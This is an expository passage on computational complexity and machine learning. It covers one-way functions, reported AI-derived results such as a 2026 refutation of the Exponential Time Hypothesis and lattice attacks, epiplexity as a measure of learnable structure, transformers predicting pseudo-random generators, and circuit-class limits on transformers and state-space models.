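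P ≠ NP might not imply that one-way functions exist, because it concerns the hardest inputs, while one-way functions must be hard to invert on typical ones. In 1995 Impagliazzo described a possible world, which he named Pessiland, where NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist, and nobody has ruled it out. Hirahara and Nanashima call it a "wonderland for machine learning" because universal extrapolation would work there.

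Both questions were still open in early December 2026. Lance Fortnow maintained in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP and that he would not live to see a proof "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including any neural network, whatever its weights. One reader replied that such confidence is hard to justify because AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research.

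The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more hopeful. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. The next day he wrote that a proof was "not far", according to *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). His confidence had fallen from 97% to 95% in October, after AI models refuted a related hypothesis, and had risen slightly after a theorem in November.

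### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The October result concerned 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses contain three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables, for some constant $c>0$. On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves the problem in time

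$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $m$ is the number of clauses. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so ETH is false. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and also counts the solutions. It therefore refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis too. Some proofs about the speed of attention in transformers relied on that version, and have lost their premise.

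Anthropic published its own refutation a day later, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Its model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies checked their proofs in the proof checker Lean. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

The speedup has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms.

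One-way functions can still exist, because the new running time is far above any polynomial. But the result limits how hard some of them can be to invert. If a circuit with a number of gates proportional to $n$ computes $f$, we can express the inversion of $f$ as a 3-SAT formula whose size is also proportional to $n$, so inverting $f$ cannot require $2^{cn}$ steps. For functions with larger circuits, the formula may have so many variables that the algorithm is slower than trying every input.

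### VP and VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The theorem concerns the permanent of a matrix. To calculate the permanent, we choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all possible choices. The determinant is the same sum with some signs reversed, and is easy to compute.

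Anthropic's proof shows that circuits of additions and multiplications need at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ gates to compute the permanent of an $n\times n$ matrix, which grows faster than every polynomial in $n$. OpenAI's bound has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3.

The theorem implies nothing about one-way functions. An algorithm that inverts a function can manipulate individual bits, which may be much more powerful than adding and multiplying numbers. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the result doesn't even imply the corresponding statement for circuits that work on bits.

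### Lattice cryptography

The November results on lattices bear more directly on one-way functions, because some of the main candidates meant to resist quantum computers are based on lattice problems. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices that runs in quasi-polynomial time, $n^{O(\log n)}$, when one parameter, the rank, stays fixed. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the exponential time that cryptographers had expected.

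The algorithm doesn't currently threaten the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that it would need vastly more computation against them than the best earlier attacks, and more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even for the smallest versions. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the advantage appears only when the lattice's algebraic structure has an extremely large degree, whereas the standards use small fixed degrees.

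CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The panel regards this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. Other researchers used OpenAI's refutation of ETH to derive slightly faster attacks for ordinary computers on structured lattices.

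None of this rules out one-way functions. The usual definition concerns ordinary computers, and even the quantum attack takes more than polynomial time. Only one candidate needs to be one-way, and Levin constructed a specific function that is one-way if any function is.

There may be stronger, unpublished attacks. Basu and Sabin reported that Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies held important unpublished results in cryptography. Matishak and Martin reported that in early December the National Security Agency told operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. But experts cited in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

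### Hard-to-predict text in training data

Ordinary training data contain keys, hashes and encrypted text, but these don't all create a gap between the two optima.

| Data | Would unlimited computation reduce the loss? | Does the difficulty depend on one-way functions? |
|---|---|---|
| One random key, on its own | No | No |
| Text, then its hash | No | No |
| Hash, then the text it came from | Yes, by at most the length of the hash | Yes, if there are too many likely texts to try |
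| Long encrypted message without its key | Yes | Yes |
| Products of large primes, then their factors | Yes | Yes |
| Theorem, then its proof | Often | Not in general |
| Measurements of a chaotic system | Usually little | Usually not |

A random 128-bit key has 128 bits of entropy, so even the Bayes-optimal predictor can't guess it. But the Bayes-optimal predictor can predict an encrypted message much better than an efficient predictor can. A thousand characters of English have about 1,000 bits of entropy, by Claude Shannon's rough estimate of one bit per character. If a cipher with a 128-bit key encrypts them as 8,000 bits, the Bayes-optimal predictor's loss on the ciphertext is about 1,128 bits, while an efficient predictor's is about 8,000.

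Keys, hashes and ciphertexts probably have little effect on the average loss. Common text encodings store at most 6 bits of them in each character. If they made up one character in a thousand, they would contribute at most 0.006 bits per character to the loss, compared with about 1 bit for English. Much of that contribution would be true entropy, which no predictor can remove. One in a thousand is only an illustration, and software repositories and server logs may well contain more.

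A mathematician usually has to search for a proof, unlike the writer of Yudkowsky's list of factors. A predictor with the same knowledge and as much computation as the mathematician could carry out a similar search, so the gap for proofs comes mainly from how much computation the predictor can do per token. Exam questions are closer to the list of factors, because the people who write them often start from the answer.

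A predictor that could write a proof from scratch might still continue someone else's poorly. It would have to infer the author's plan from the first few lines, which is an inversion problem. Inferring a plan is probably easier than recovering the key from a cipher designed to hide it, because authors usually try to make their plans clear.

Predictions of chaotic systems such as the weather are limited mostly by missing information. If an error doubles at every step, an uncertainty of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity itself after 30 steps, and even unlimited computation can't supply the missing digits. If we knew the starting state exactly, we could simulate $n$ steps efficiently, using only about $n$ extra bits of precision. Inferring the state from noisy measurements can be harder. The theorem also may not cover quantum processes that ordinary computers can't simulate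 efficiently.

No theorem proves that ordinary prose has a large gap between the two optima. If an efficient process generated prose and every efficient predictor predicted it noticeably worse than an unbounded one, the process would yield a one-way function, which cryptographers could use to build ciphers.

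## How much structure a bounded observer can learn from data

A predictor's final loss measures what it still can't predict, but not how much it has learned. An efficient predictor has a loss of about 1 bit per bit on both coin flips and ciphertext, and it can learn almost nothing from either. A model of English also ends with a substantial loss, but it learns a great deal in training. In January 2026 Finzi and colleagues proposed separate measures of these two quantities for an observer with limited time. Time-bounded entropy is the part of the data that stays unpredictable to the observer, and epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") is the amount of structure the observer can learn.

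### The shortest time-limited description

The definitions use time-limited probabilistic models. For strings of $n$ bits, such a model is a program that can do two things within $T(n)$ steps: calculate the probability of any given string, and draw random strings with exactly those probabilities. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of these programs and $|P|$ the length of program $P$ in bits. To send someone a dataset $X$, we can send a program and then the data encoded with it, which takes about as many bits as the program's log loss. The best program minimises the expected total:

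$$P^*=\operatorname*{argmin}_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy are the two parts of this minimum:

$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\Big].$$

If the cipher's code takes 10,000 bits, a program containing the code and the 128-bit secret key shared by the 1,024-bit records can predict every record from its serial number. The description then takes 10,128 bits however many records there are. A program that gives even odds on every bit is very short but has a loss of 1,024 bits per record. For nine records, the loss is 9,216 bits, so the even-odds program gives the shorter description, almost all of which is time-bounded entropy. For ten records, the loss would be 10,240 bits, so the program with the key gives the shorter description. Epiplexity jumps to 10,128 bits and time-bounded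 entropy falls to zero.

Finzi and colleagues say their time limit covers training as well as prediction, unlike the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy of Xu and colleagues. A program can store a network's weights, which makes it longer, or store a training procedure and rerun it, which takes more time. But the minimum is over all programs, including the one with the secret key, even though no feasible training method could find that program. Time-bounded entropy is therefore the loss of a compute-bounded optimum with a penalty for length, and the best program found by feasible training can do much worse.

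### Pseudorandom data have almost no epiplexity

Let $G$ be a generator that stretches a random $k$-bit seed $U_k$ to $n$ bits, and suppose that no efficient test distinguishes its output from coin flips with an advantage above $\varepsilon(k)$. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial time limits and some constant $c$,

$$n-2-n\varepsilon(k)<H_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k))\le n+c,\qquad S_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k))\le c+n\varepsilon(k).$$

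The proof bounds how often an efficient model can save at least $t$ bits compared with even odds. The model saves that much on a string only if it gives the string a probability of at least $2^{-(n-t)}$. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most $2^{n-t}$ strings qualify, and coin flips produce a qualifying string with probability at most $2^{-t}$. An efficient test can check whether a string qualifies, so the generator produces a qualifying string with probability at most $2^{-t}+\varepsilon(k)$. Summing these bounds over all $t$ shows that the average saving is at most a bit or two, plus $n\varepsilon(k)$. The short program for even odds describes the data in $n+c$ bits, so the best program can't be much longer than it.

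The result depends on the requirement that a model can calculate probabilities. The generator is a short, fast program that produces strings with exactly the right distribution. Its output therefore has low time-limited Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only the length of a program that prints a string quickly. But to calculate the probability of a given string, a program must find out whether any seed produces it.

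Proving that any data have high epiplexity is much harder. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues show that some distributions over $n$-bit strings have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as $\log n$. They use pairs $(x,F_K(x))$, where the function $F_K$ looks random to anyone without its key $K$. A program that contains the key describes the pairs well, but one too short to contain it can do well for only a negligible share of keys, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish $F_K$ from a random function. If the key has $m$ bits, there are only about $2m$ programs of up to $\log_2 m$ bits, so for at least one key none of them does well.

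The argument fails for much longer programs because there are so many of them that their shares of the keys, though each negligible, might add up to all the keys. For a million-bit string, $\log_2 n$ is only about 20, whereas trained language models contain gigabytes. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem falls far short of the growth they estimate for natural data.

### Plaintext before hash, or hash before plaintext

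The order of the data doesn't affect the total loss of an unbounded predictor. Suppose that each line of a dataset contains a random 256-bit plaintext and its 256-bit hash:

| Predictor and order | Loss on the plaintext | Loss on the hash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, plaintext first | 256 | 0 | 256 |
| Unbounded, hash first | less than 1 | about 256 | 256 |
| Bounded, plaintext first | 256 | 0 | 256 |
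| Bounded, hash first | about 256 | about 256 | about 512 |

The last row assumes that guessing is the fastest way to invert the hash and that the predictor can't make many guesses. Testing a billion plaintexts would reduce the total by only about 30 bits, as would testing a billion candidates for a record's seed.

The theorem that Finzi and colleagues prove about order guarantees a much smaller gap. Let $f$ be a one-way function that maps the $n$-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves, let $X$ be a random $n$-bit string, and let $Y=f(X)$. Write $L_{XY}=H_{\text{Poly}}(X)+H_{\text{Poly}}(Y\mid X)$ for the total time-bounded entropy when $X$ comes first, and $L_{YX}$ for the total when $Y$ comes first. For every constant $c$,

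$$L_{YX}-L_{XY}>c\log_2 n$$

once $n$ is large enough. The proof turns the predictor into an attacker that samples one guess at $X$. As with the seeds, a success probability of $p$ implies an expected loss of at least $\log_2 1/p$ bits. One-wayness guarantees only that $p$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every $c$. A gap of 256 bits requires the much stronger assumption that $p$ is about $2^{-256}$.

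The order of the data also affects how much there is to learn from it. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but inferring the moves from the position is hard. With enough compute, putting the position first gave both a higher time-bounded entropy and a higher epiplexity. Despite its higher loss in the original training, the model that had seen the position first solved chess puzzles about as well as the other after further training on other tasks, and was considerably more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

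### Models richer than the rule behind the data

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, and estimated both measures for three rules:

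| Rule | Typical behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | High | Low |
| 54 | Moving patterns that collide | Medium | High |

Under rule 54, small patterns called gliders travel along the row and interact. A model that can't simulate every step can still predict well if it has learned to identify the gliders and predict the results of their collisions. A program that does this is much longer than the rule itself.

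But these estimates don't follow the formal definition. Simulating 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 table look-ups, far fewer operations than one run of even the smallest network in the experiment. A short simulator would therefore predict all three datasets perfectly within the time limit, leaving almost no time-bounded entropy and very little epiplexity. The estimates instead describe transformers that must produce the final row without writing out the intermediate ones. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to one architecture as a source of error and expect such errors to be minor in most cases, but here the restriction determines the result.

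In the next experiment, some transformers predicted the row after 64 steps of rule 54 directly, while others wrote out the row after every fourth step. At low compute budgets, the direct models gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with compute. Above a threshold, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to simulate the rule. Writing out a row only every 8, 16 or 32 steps gave no advantage.

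More computation can thus reduce the amount of structure an observer needs. In chess, for example, a short program could play perfectly by searching every line to the end, but the search would take exponential time. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues expect, however, that more compute usually reveals more structure in natural data at realistic budgets.

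A predictor may also need methods that the program that generated the data never uses. In one test, transformers received a 32-cell row with up to five cells hidden and had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. Their loss converged to 1 bit per hidden cell, the theoretical minimum, but the compute required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the networks tried every combination. Epiplexity rose too, although generating the data only requires running the rule and deleting a few cells.

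In an easier test, the input gave only some of the transition probabilities of a Markov chain with eight symbols. The trained transformer used those and estimated the others from the sequence. Its epiplexity was higher when some probabilities were missing than when all or none were, because it then needed both methods.

### Estimates from loss curves

Nobody can search all programs for the shortest description, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's weights can greatly overstate what it has learned, so they describe the training process instead. In the simpler method, called prequential coding, the network $P_i$ encodes each new training example $Z_i$ and then trains on it to become $P_{i+1}$. The total code describes both the data and the final network $P_M$. Subtracting the cost of the same data under $P_M$ leaves an estimate for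 the network alone:

$$|P_M|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Big).$$

The estimate of how much structure a bounded observer learns from data is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 3 bits to 2 bits per token over a million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is 500,000 bits. For random data the loss never falls, and for very simple data it falls almost at once, so both give small estimates.

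The method isn't rigorous. Both code lengths are upper bounds, so their difference needn't bound anything, and a program of the estimated length might not run within the time limit. A more careful method, requential coding, trains a "student" network on tokens sampled from a "teacher". The receiver has an identical copy of the student, so encoding each sample takes about as many bits as the KL divergence from the teacher to the student. Summing these over training gives the length of an actual code whose running time is known and which reproduces the student. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute as the prequential estimate. Prequential estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets by structure in mostly the same order.

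Finzi and colleagues used requential coding and models of up to 160 million parameters to compare the epiplexity of web text, chess games and small images, with 5 billion tokens of each. Web text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact values of pixels. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three datasets.

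They also extrapolated to larger datasets from published scaling laws. If the loss of a very large model trained on $D$ tokens is $E+(D_0/D)^\beta$, the area under the curve for a dataset of $D$ tokens approaches

$$S_\infty=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}D^{1-\beta}.$$

For a trillion tokens of language, the formula with the fitted constants ($\beta=0.285$, $D_0=1.49\times10^9$) gives about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes. That is 0.09 bits per token, compared with about 2.7 bits of time-bounded entropy. The same formula gives about 5 billion bits for a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images. Any error in the fitted curves also affects these figures.

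Finzi and colleagues suggest that high-epiplexity data may be better for training. As evidence, they cite a method that favours the sources of text on which the loss is falling fastest. Compared with ordinary sampling, this method raised the estimated epiplexity and improved results on later tests for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. This is only one comparison, and they stress that a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a given task.

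Epiplexity also depends on the information the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. An estimate can also be far too low if training stalls, as it did in some experiments on random-number generators.

### Transformers trained on random-number generators

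A linear congruential generator produces each number from the last by the rule $x_{t+1}=(ax_t+c)\bmod m$. With $a=5$, $c=3$, $m=16$ and a first number of 1, the sequence begins

$$1,\ 8,\ 11,\ 10,\ 5,\ 12,\ 15,\ 14,\ 9,\ 0,\ 3,\ 2,\ \dots$$

The numbers alternate between odd and even, so the lowest binary digit repeats every two steps. The lowest two digits together repeat every four steps, and the lowest three every eight. For example, 11 (1011 in binary) has the same last three digits as the number eight places later, 3 (0011).

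Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) found in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* that transformers learn to use this pattern. To predict the number at position $t$, a one-layer network trained with $m=2{,}048$ attends mainly to the number $2^k$ places earlier, for the largest $k$ that stays within the sequence. It copies the lowest $k$ digits from that number and uses other earlier numbers to work out the rest. Its accuracy jumps each time the position reaches a power of two. When the researchers masked all but the most strongly attended position, the network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones.

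If the modulus varies, the network also has to infer it. One attention head estimated it from the largest number so far. Replacing that head's output with its output for a modulus of 1,024 often made the network predict numbers below 1,024, although the true modulus was 2,048. The network needed at least three layers for this task.

Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because they hide the state $x_t$. They shift, combine and rotate its digits, and output only some of the result. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* extended the experiments to these generators:

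| Generator | Largest modulus learned | Layers | Earlier outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed modulus | $2^{32}$ | 2 | Grows as about $m^{1/4}$ |
| Linear, new modulus | $2^{16}$ | 6 | Grows as about $m^{0.24}$ to $m^{0.33}$ |
| Permuted, fixed modulus | $2^{22}$ | 4 | About $\tfrac12\sqrt m$ |

The accuracy required was 100% in the first row, 60% in the second and 90% in the third. In a separate test on a linear generator with $m=2^{16}$, a network that saw only the top digit of each number predicted the next one with 95% accuracy after 256 outputs.

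Training from random weights stalled on permuted generators with a modulus of $2^{20}$. After 75,000 steps, the network was only 4% accurate at the 640th output. A network of the same design reached 97% when it started from weights trained on a smaller modulus and saw a few easier sequences early in training. The first network's loss had hardly fallen, so anyone estimating structure from its loss curve would have found almost none in data that the second network predicted well. Weights that predicted the data well existed, but training from random weights didn't find them in 75,000 steps. The successful networks grouped numbers by their patterns of binary digits, but the researchers have only partly explained how the networks make predictions.

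*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that transformers can run two common pseudo-random number generators, a linear generator and the Mersenne Twister. Running a generator with known settings is much easier than inferring its hidden state from the output.

### Why these generators aren't secure

Simple algebra can recover the parameters of a linear generator whose modulus is known. The first three numbers in the example are 1, 8 and 11, with differences of 7 and 3. Each difference is $a$ times the one before, modulo 16, so $7a$ must leave a remainder of 3. The only solution is $a=5$, and then $c=8-5=3$. A predictor that uses this method has no loss from the fourth number on. The transformers needed far more outputs, so training found a method that uses data much less effectively than the best efficient one.

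Predicting permuted generators involves a tradeoff between data and computation. In principle, about five outputs are enough to identify the multiplier, the increment and the state. Finding them by exhaustive search takes about $3.75\,m^{2.5}$ operations, or $1.4\times10^{17}$ for $m=2^{22}$. The trained transformer needs about 1,000 outputs but far less computation per sequence.

NumPy's default generator has a modulus of $2^{128}$. If the square-root trend continued, a transformer would need about $2^{63}$ outputs to predict it. But an attack that Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues published in 2020 recovers the generator's state from 64 outputs, given the multiplier, in at most about 20,000 hours of processor time.

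These generators were designed for speed and good statistical behaviour. A permuted generator with a 49-bit state passes BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, while a linear one needs 88 bits. BigCrush is a fixed set of tests, whereas a secure generator must pass the next-bit test against every efficient predictor. It is an open question how close transformers can come to predicting generators designed to meet that standard.

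## What fixed-depth transformers and state-space models cannot compute

A transformer has a tighter limit than polynomial running time. It processes all the tokens in its context in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so the number of steps it can do in sequence doesn't grow with the length of the input. Theorists describe this limit using circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input bit to the output, which is the number of steps the circuit must do in sequence.

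A calculation with a million operations might need only 20 levels if most of the operations can run at the same time, but it needs a million levels if each operation depends on the result of the one before.

### TC0 and NC1

TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least $k$ of them are 1.

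Such circuits can compute a lot in a few levels. For example, they can determine whether the number of ones among $n$ bits is odd (the parity problem). Let $T_k$ be the output of a gate that checks for at least $k$ ones. If there are $j$ ones, then $T_1,\dots,T_j$ equal 1 and the rest equal 0, so $T_1-T_2+T_3-\dots$ is 1 when $j$ is odd and 0 when $j$ is even. Another threshold gate can check whether this sum is at least 1. TC0 circuits can also sort lists and multiply or divide long numbers.

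NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. It contains TC0, because a tree of two-input gates can count ones in logarithmic depth. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0. A smaller class, AC0, contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, but no threshold gates. Several researchers proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC0.

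### From a transformer to threshold gates

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that everything a transformer computes in one pass is in TC0. They assume a fixed number of layers, a fixed width, and at most $c\log_2 n$ bits for each number, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so the assumption allows more precision than the 16-bit numbers common in practice.

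In each layer, every token compares its query vector with the key vectors of other tokens, and receives an average of their value vectors weighted by the exponentials of the resulting scores. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Threshold gates can reproduce all of this:

1. Each score depends on only two tokens, and therefore on at most $b\log_2 n$ bits for some constant $b$. Those bits have $n^b$ possible values, so a table with one entry for each value gives the answer in constant depth and polynomial size.
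2. To normalise the weights, the circuit adds up the exponentials of $n$ scores. Threshold gates can add $n$ short numbers in constant depth.
3. More tables divide each exponential by the total and multiply it by the value vector, and a second sum combines the results.
4. The feed-forward network acts on one token at a time, so it also becomes a table.

A transformer with $d$ layers can be converted into a circuit of depth $3+(9+2d_\oplus)d$, where $d_\oplus$ is the depth needed to add $n$ numbers. The circuit's depth doesn't depend on $n$. For a transformer with 100 layers, it is more than 900 levels of gates.

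The theorem in this form allows an unrelated circuit for each input length. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves the stronger result that one simple rule can generate the circuits for all lengths. *Transformers in Uniform TC^0* (2024) extends the bound to transformers with far more numerical precision than is practical.

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) recounts that transformers whose attention heads each select a single token can compute only functions in AC0, so they can't compute parity.

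### Three shuffles of five cards

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem matters only if some useful problem lies outside TC0. The standard candidate is tracking five objects through a sequence of shuffles. Take five cards in the order ABCDE:

| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cards | BACDE |
| Move the first card to the back | ACDEB |
| Reverse the last three cards | ACBED |

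If we exchange the first two shuffles, the result is CBAED instead, so counting how often each shuffle occurs isn't enough.

We can still work in parallel by combining shuffles before applying them. The last two shuffles together take the cards from positions 2, 3, 1, 5 and 4, in that order, which turns BACDE into ACBED in one step. Combining neighbours in pairs reduces 1,024 shuffles to 512, then 256, and so on, until a single shuffle is left after ten rounds. Each combination is a look-up in a 120-by-120 table, so the calculation has logarithmic depth and the problem is in NC1.

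David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is also complete for NC1, which means that a very simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into a sequence of shuffles. The translation represents each true/false statement by shuffles whose combined effect is $\sigma$ if the statement is true and which cancel out if it is false. Here $\sigma$ is a five-cycle, which moves the cards through all five positions in a single loop.

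Suppose that the shuffles for $x$ have the effect $\sigma$ or nothing, and those for $y$ have the effect $\tau$ or nothing. To represent "$x$ and $y$", we perform the shuffles for $x$, then those for $y$, then undo those for $x$ and undo those for $y$. If either statement is false, everything cancels. If both are true, the effect is $\sigma\tau\sigma^{-1}\tau^{-1}$, applied from left to right. For the loops

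$$\sigma:\ 1\to2\to3\to4\to5\to1,\qquad \tau:\ 1\to3\to5\to4\to2\to1,$$

the combined effect is the loop $1\to3\to2\to5\to4\to1$, which is another five-cycle. For example, $\sigma$ moves a card from position 1 to 2, $\tau$ moves it back to 1, $\sigma^{-1}$ moves it to 5 and $\tau^{-1}$ moves it to 3.

We can repeat the construction for larger formulas because negation needs one extra fixed shuffle and renumbering the positions turns any five-cycle into any other. Each level of a formula multiplies the number of shuffles by at most four, so a formula with $\log_2 n$ levels needs at most about $n^2$ shuffles. The method fails with four cards because three nested rounds of doing and undoing always leave the cards where they began.

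If TC0 contained the shuffle problem, it would contain all of NC1. So if the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth and limited precision can track shuffles of every length. The same would be true of other NC1-complete tasks, such as evaluating nested true/false expressions. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses shuffles as its model task for this reason.

### State-space models and the recurrent designs that escape

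State-space models look better suited to this task because they carry a memory from token to token. Their memory $h_t$ follows a linear rule:

$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}B_sx_s,$$

if the memory starts at zero. In the S4 design, every $A_t$ is the same matrix. In S6, which Mamba uses, $A_t$ depends on the token but is diagonal. The products are therefore powers of one matrix or products of ordinary numbers, and TC0 circuits can calculate both. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) concludes that neither design can track five shuffled objects if TC0 and NC1 differ.

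An ordinary recurrent network avoids this limit because it applies a nonlinear function at every step, so its history doesn't reduce to such a sum. A linear network can avoid it too if it can apply a suitable matrix for each token. For example, each shuffle of five cards can be written as a 5-by-5 matrix of zeros and ones, and multiplying those matrices in order gives the exact position of every card.

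The DeltaNet design uses matrices of the form $A_t=I-\beta kk^{\mathsf T}$, where the token determines the number $\beta$ and the unit vector $k$. If $\beta=2$ and $k$ has the entries $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ in positions $i$ and $j$ and zeros elsewhere, multiplying the memory by $A_t$ swaps its entries $i$ and $j$. The original design kept $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which rules out swaps. In 2024, Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proposed extending the range to 2. Any shuffle of five cards takes at most four swaps, so DeltaProduct, a 2025 design by Julien Siems and colleagues, multiplies several such matrices per token.

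These designs lose some parallelism. Multiplying $n$ general matrices takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds even with unlimited parallel hardware.

### Written steps, extra layers, loops and blank tokens

A transformer can also compute more than a single pass allows by writing out intermediate results, known as a chain of thought. Each new token requires another pass through the layers, so the total depth grows with the number of tokens written. To track shuffles, the network writes the order of the cards after each shuffle, so each pass only has to look up the next result in a table.

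Fortnow's argument that written steps make any polynomial-time computation possible uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A circuit of small constant depth can compute the machine's next state from its current one, so a network can write out the states one by one, and it needs only the latest state to compute the next.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, for an input of length $n$, a chain of thought with about $\log n$ steps adds little to what a transformer can compute, while a number of steps proportional to $n$ is enough for shuffles and every other task with a fixed number of possible states.

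More layers help in a similar way. A transformer with about $\log n$ layers can combine shuffles in pairs, and it can reuse the same layers in each round instead of having separate weights for each one.

Blank tokens, also called padding or pause tokens, add parallel computation but no depth. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that with enough of them, a transformer can compute everything in TC0. The construction assigns a blank token to each gate of a threshold circuit. Each blank token attends to the tokens holding its gate's inputs. Attention returns the fraction of those inputs that equal 1, and the network compares this fraction with the gate's threshold.

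| Addition to a fixed-depth transformer | What it can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Polynomially many blank tokens | All of TC0 |
| About $\log n$ layers or loops | Shuffles of five cards, and whether two points in a graph are connected |
| Polynomially many blank tokens and about $\log n$ loops | Everything that threshold circuits of logarithmic depth can compute |
| About $n$ written steps | Any task with a fixed number of states |
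| Polynomially many written steps | Everything in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal published the results on layers and loops in two 2025 papers. None of these additions would help with the fresh-seed records, because even the last row allows only polynomial time.

### Trained networks on shuffles

*The Illusion of State* also trained networks to combine sequences of permutations and counted the layers they needed for 90% accuracy. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences. An ordinary recurrent network and a state-space model whose matrices depended on the input each needed only one layer at every length tested.

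Merrill and Sabharwal measured this growth for transformers in 2025, using the 60 shuffles of five cards that consist of an even number of swaps. The number of layers needed for $n$ shuffles was close to $4.8\log_2 n-15.8$, or about five more layers each time $n$ doubled. Widening the network helped much less, as doubling its width added about seven shuffles to the length it could handle.

Transformers can learn to combine neighbours. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* trained them to output the arrangement after every shuffle, given only the shuffles. Some learned to combine shuffles in a tree. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which halves the possible arrangements, and then used a tree to determine which of the remaining arrangements was correct. The first kind tended to handle longer sequences better.

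Siems and colleagues trained DeltaProduct on sequences of 128 shuffles. A single layer with four swap-like matrices per token learned the five-card task and could also handle longer sequences than it was trained on. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers, especially shallow ones, combined permutations much more accurately when they wrote out the steps.

### Proved limits and assumed ones

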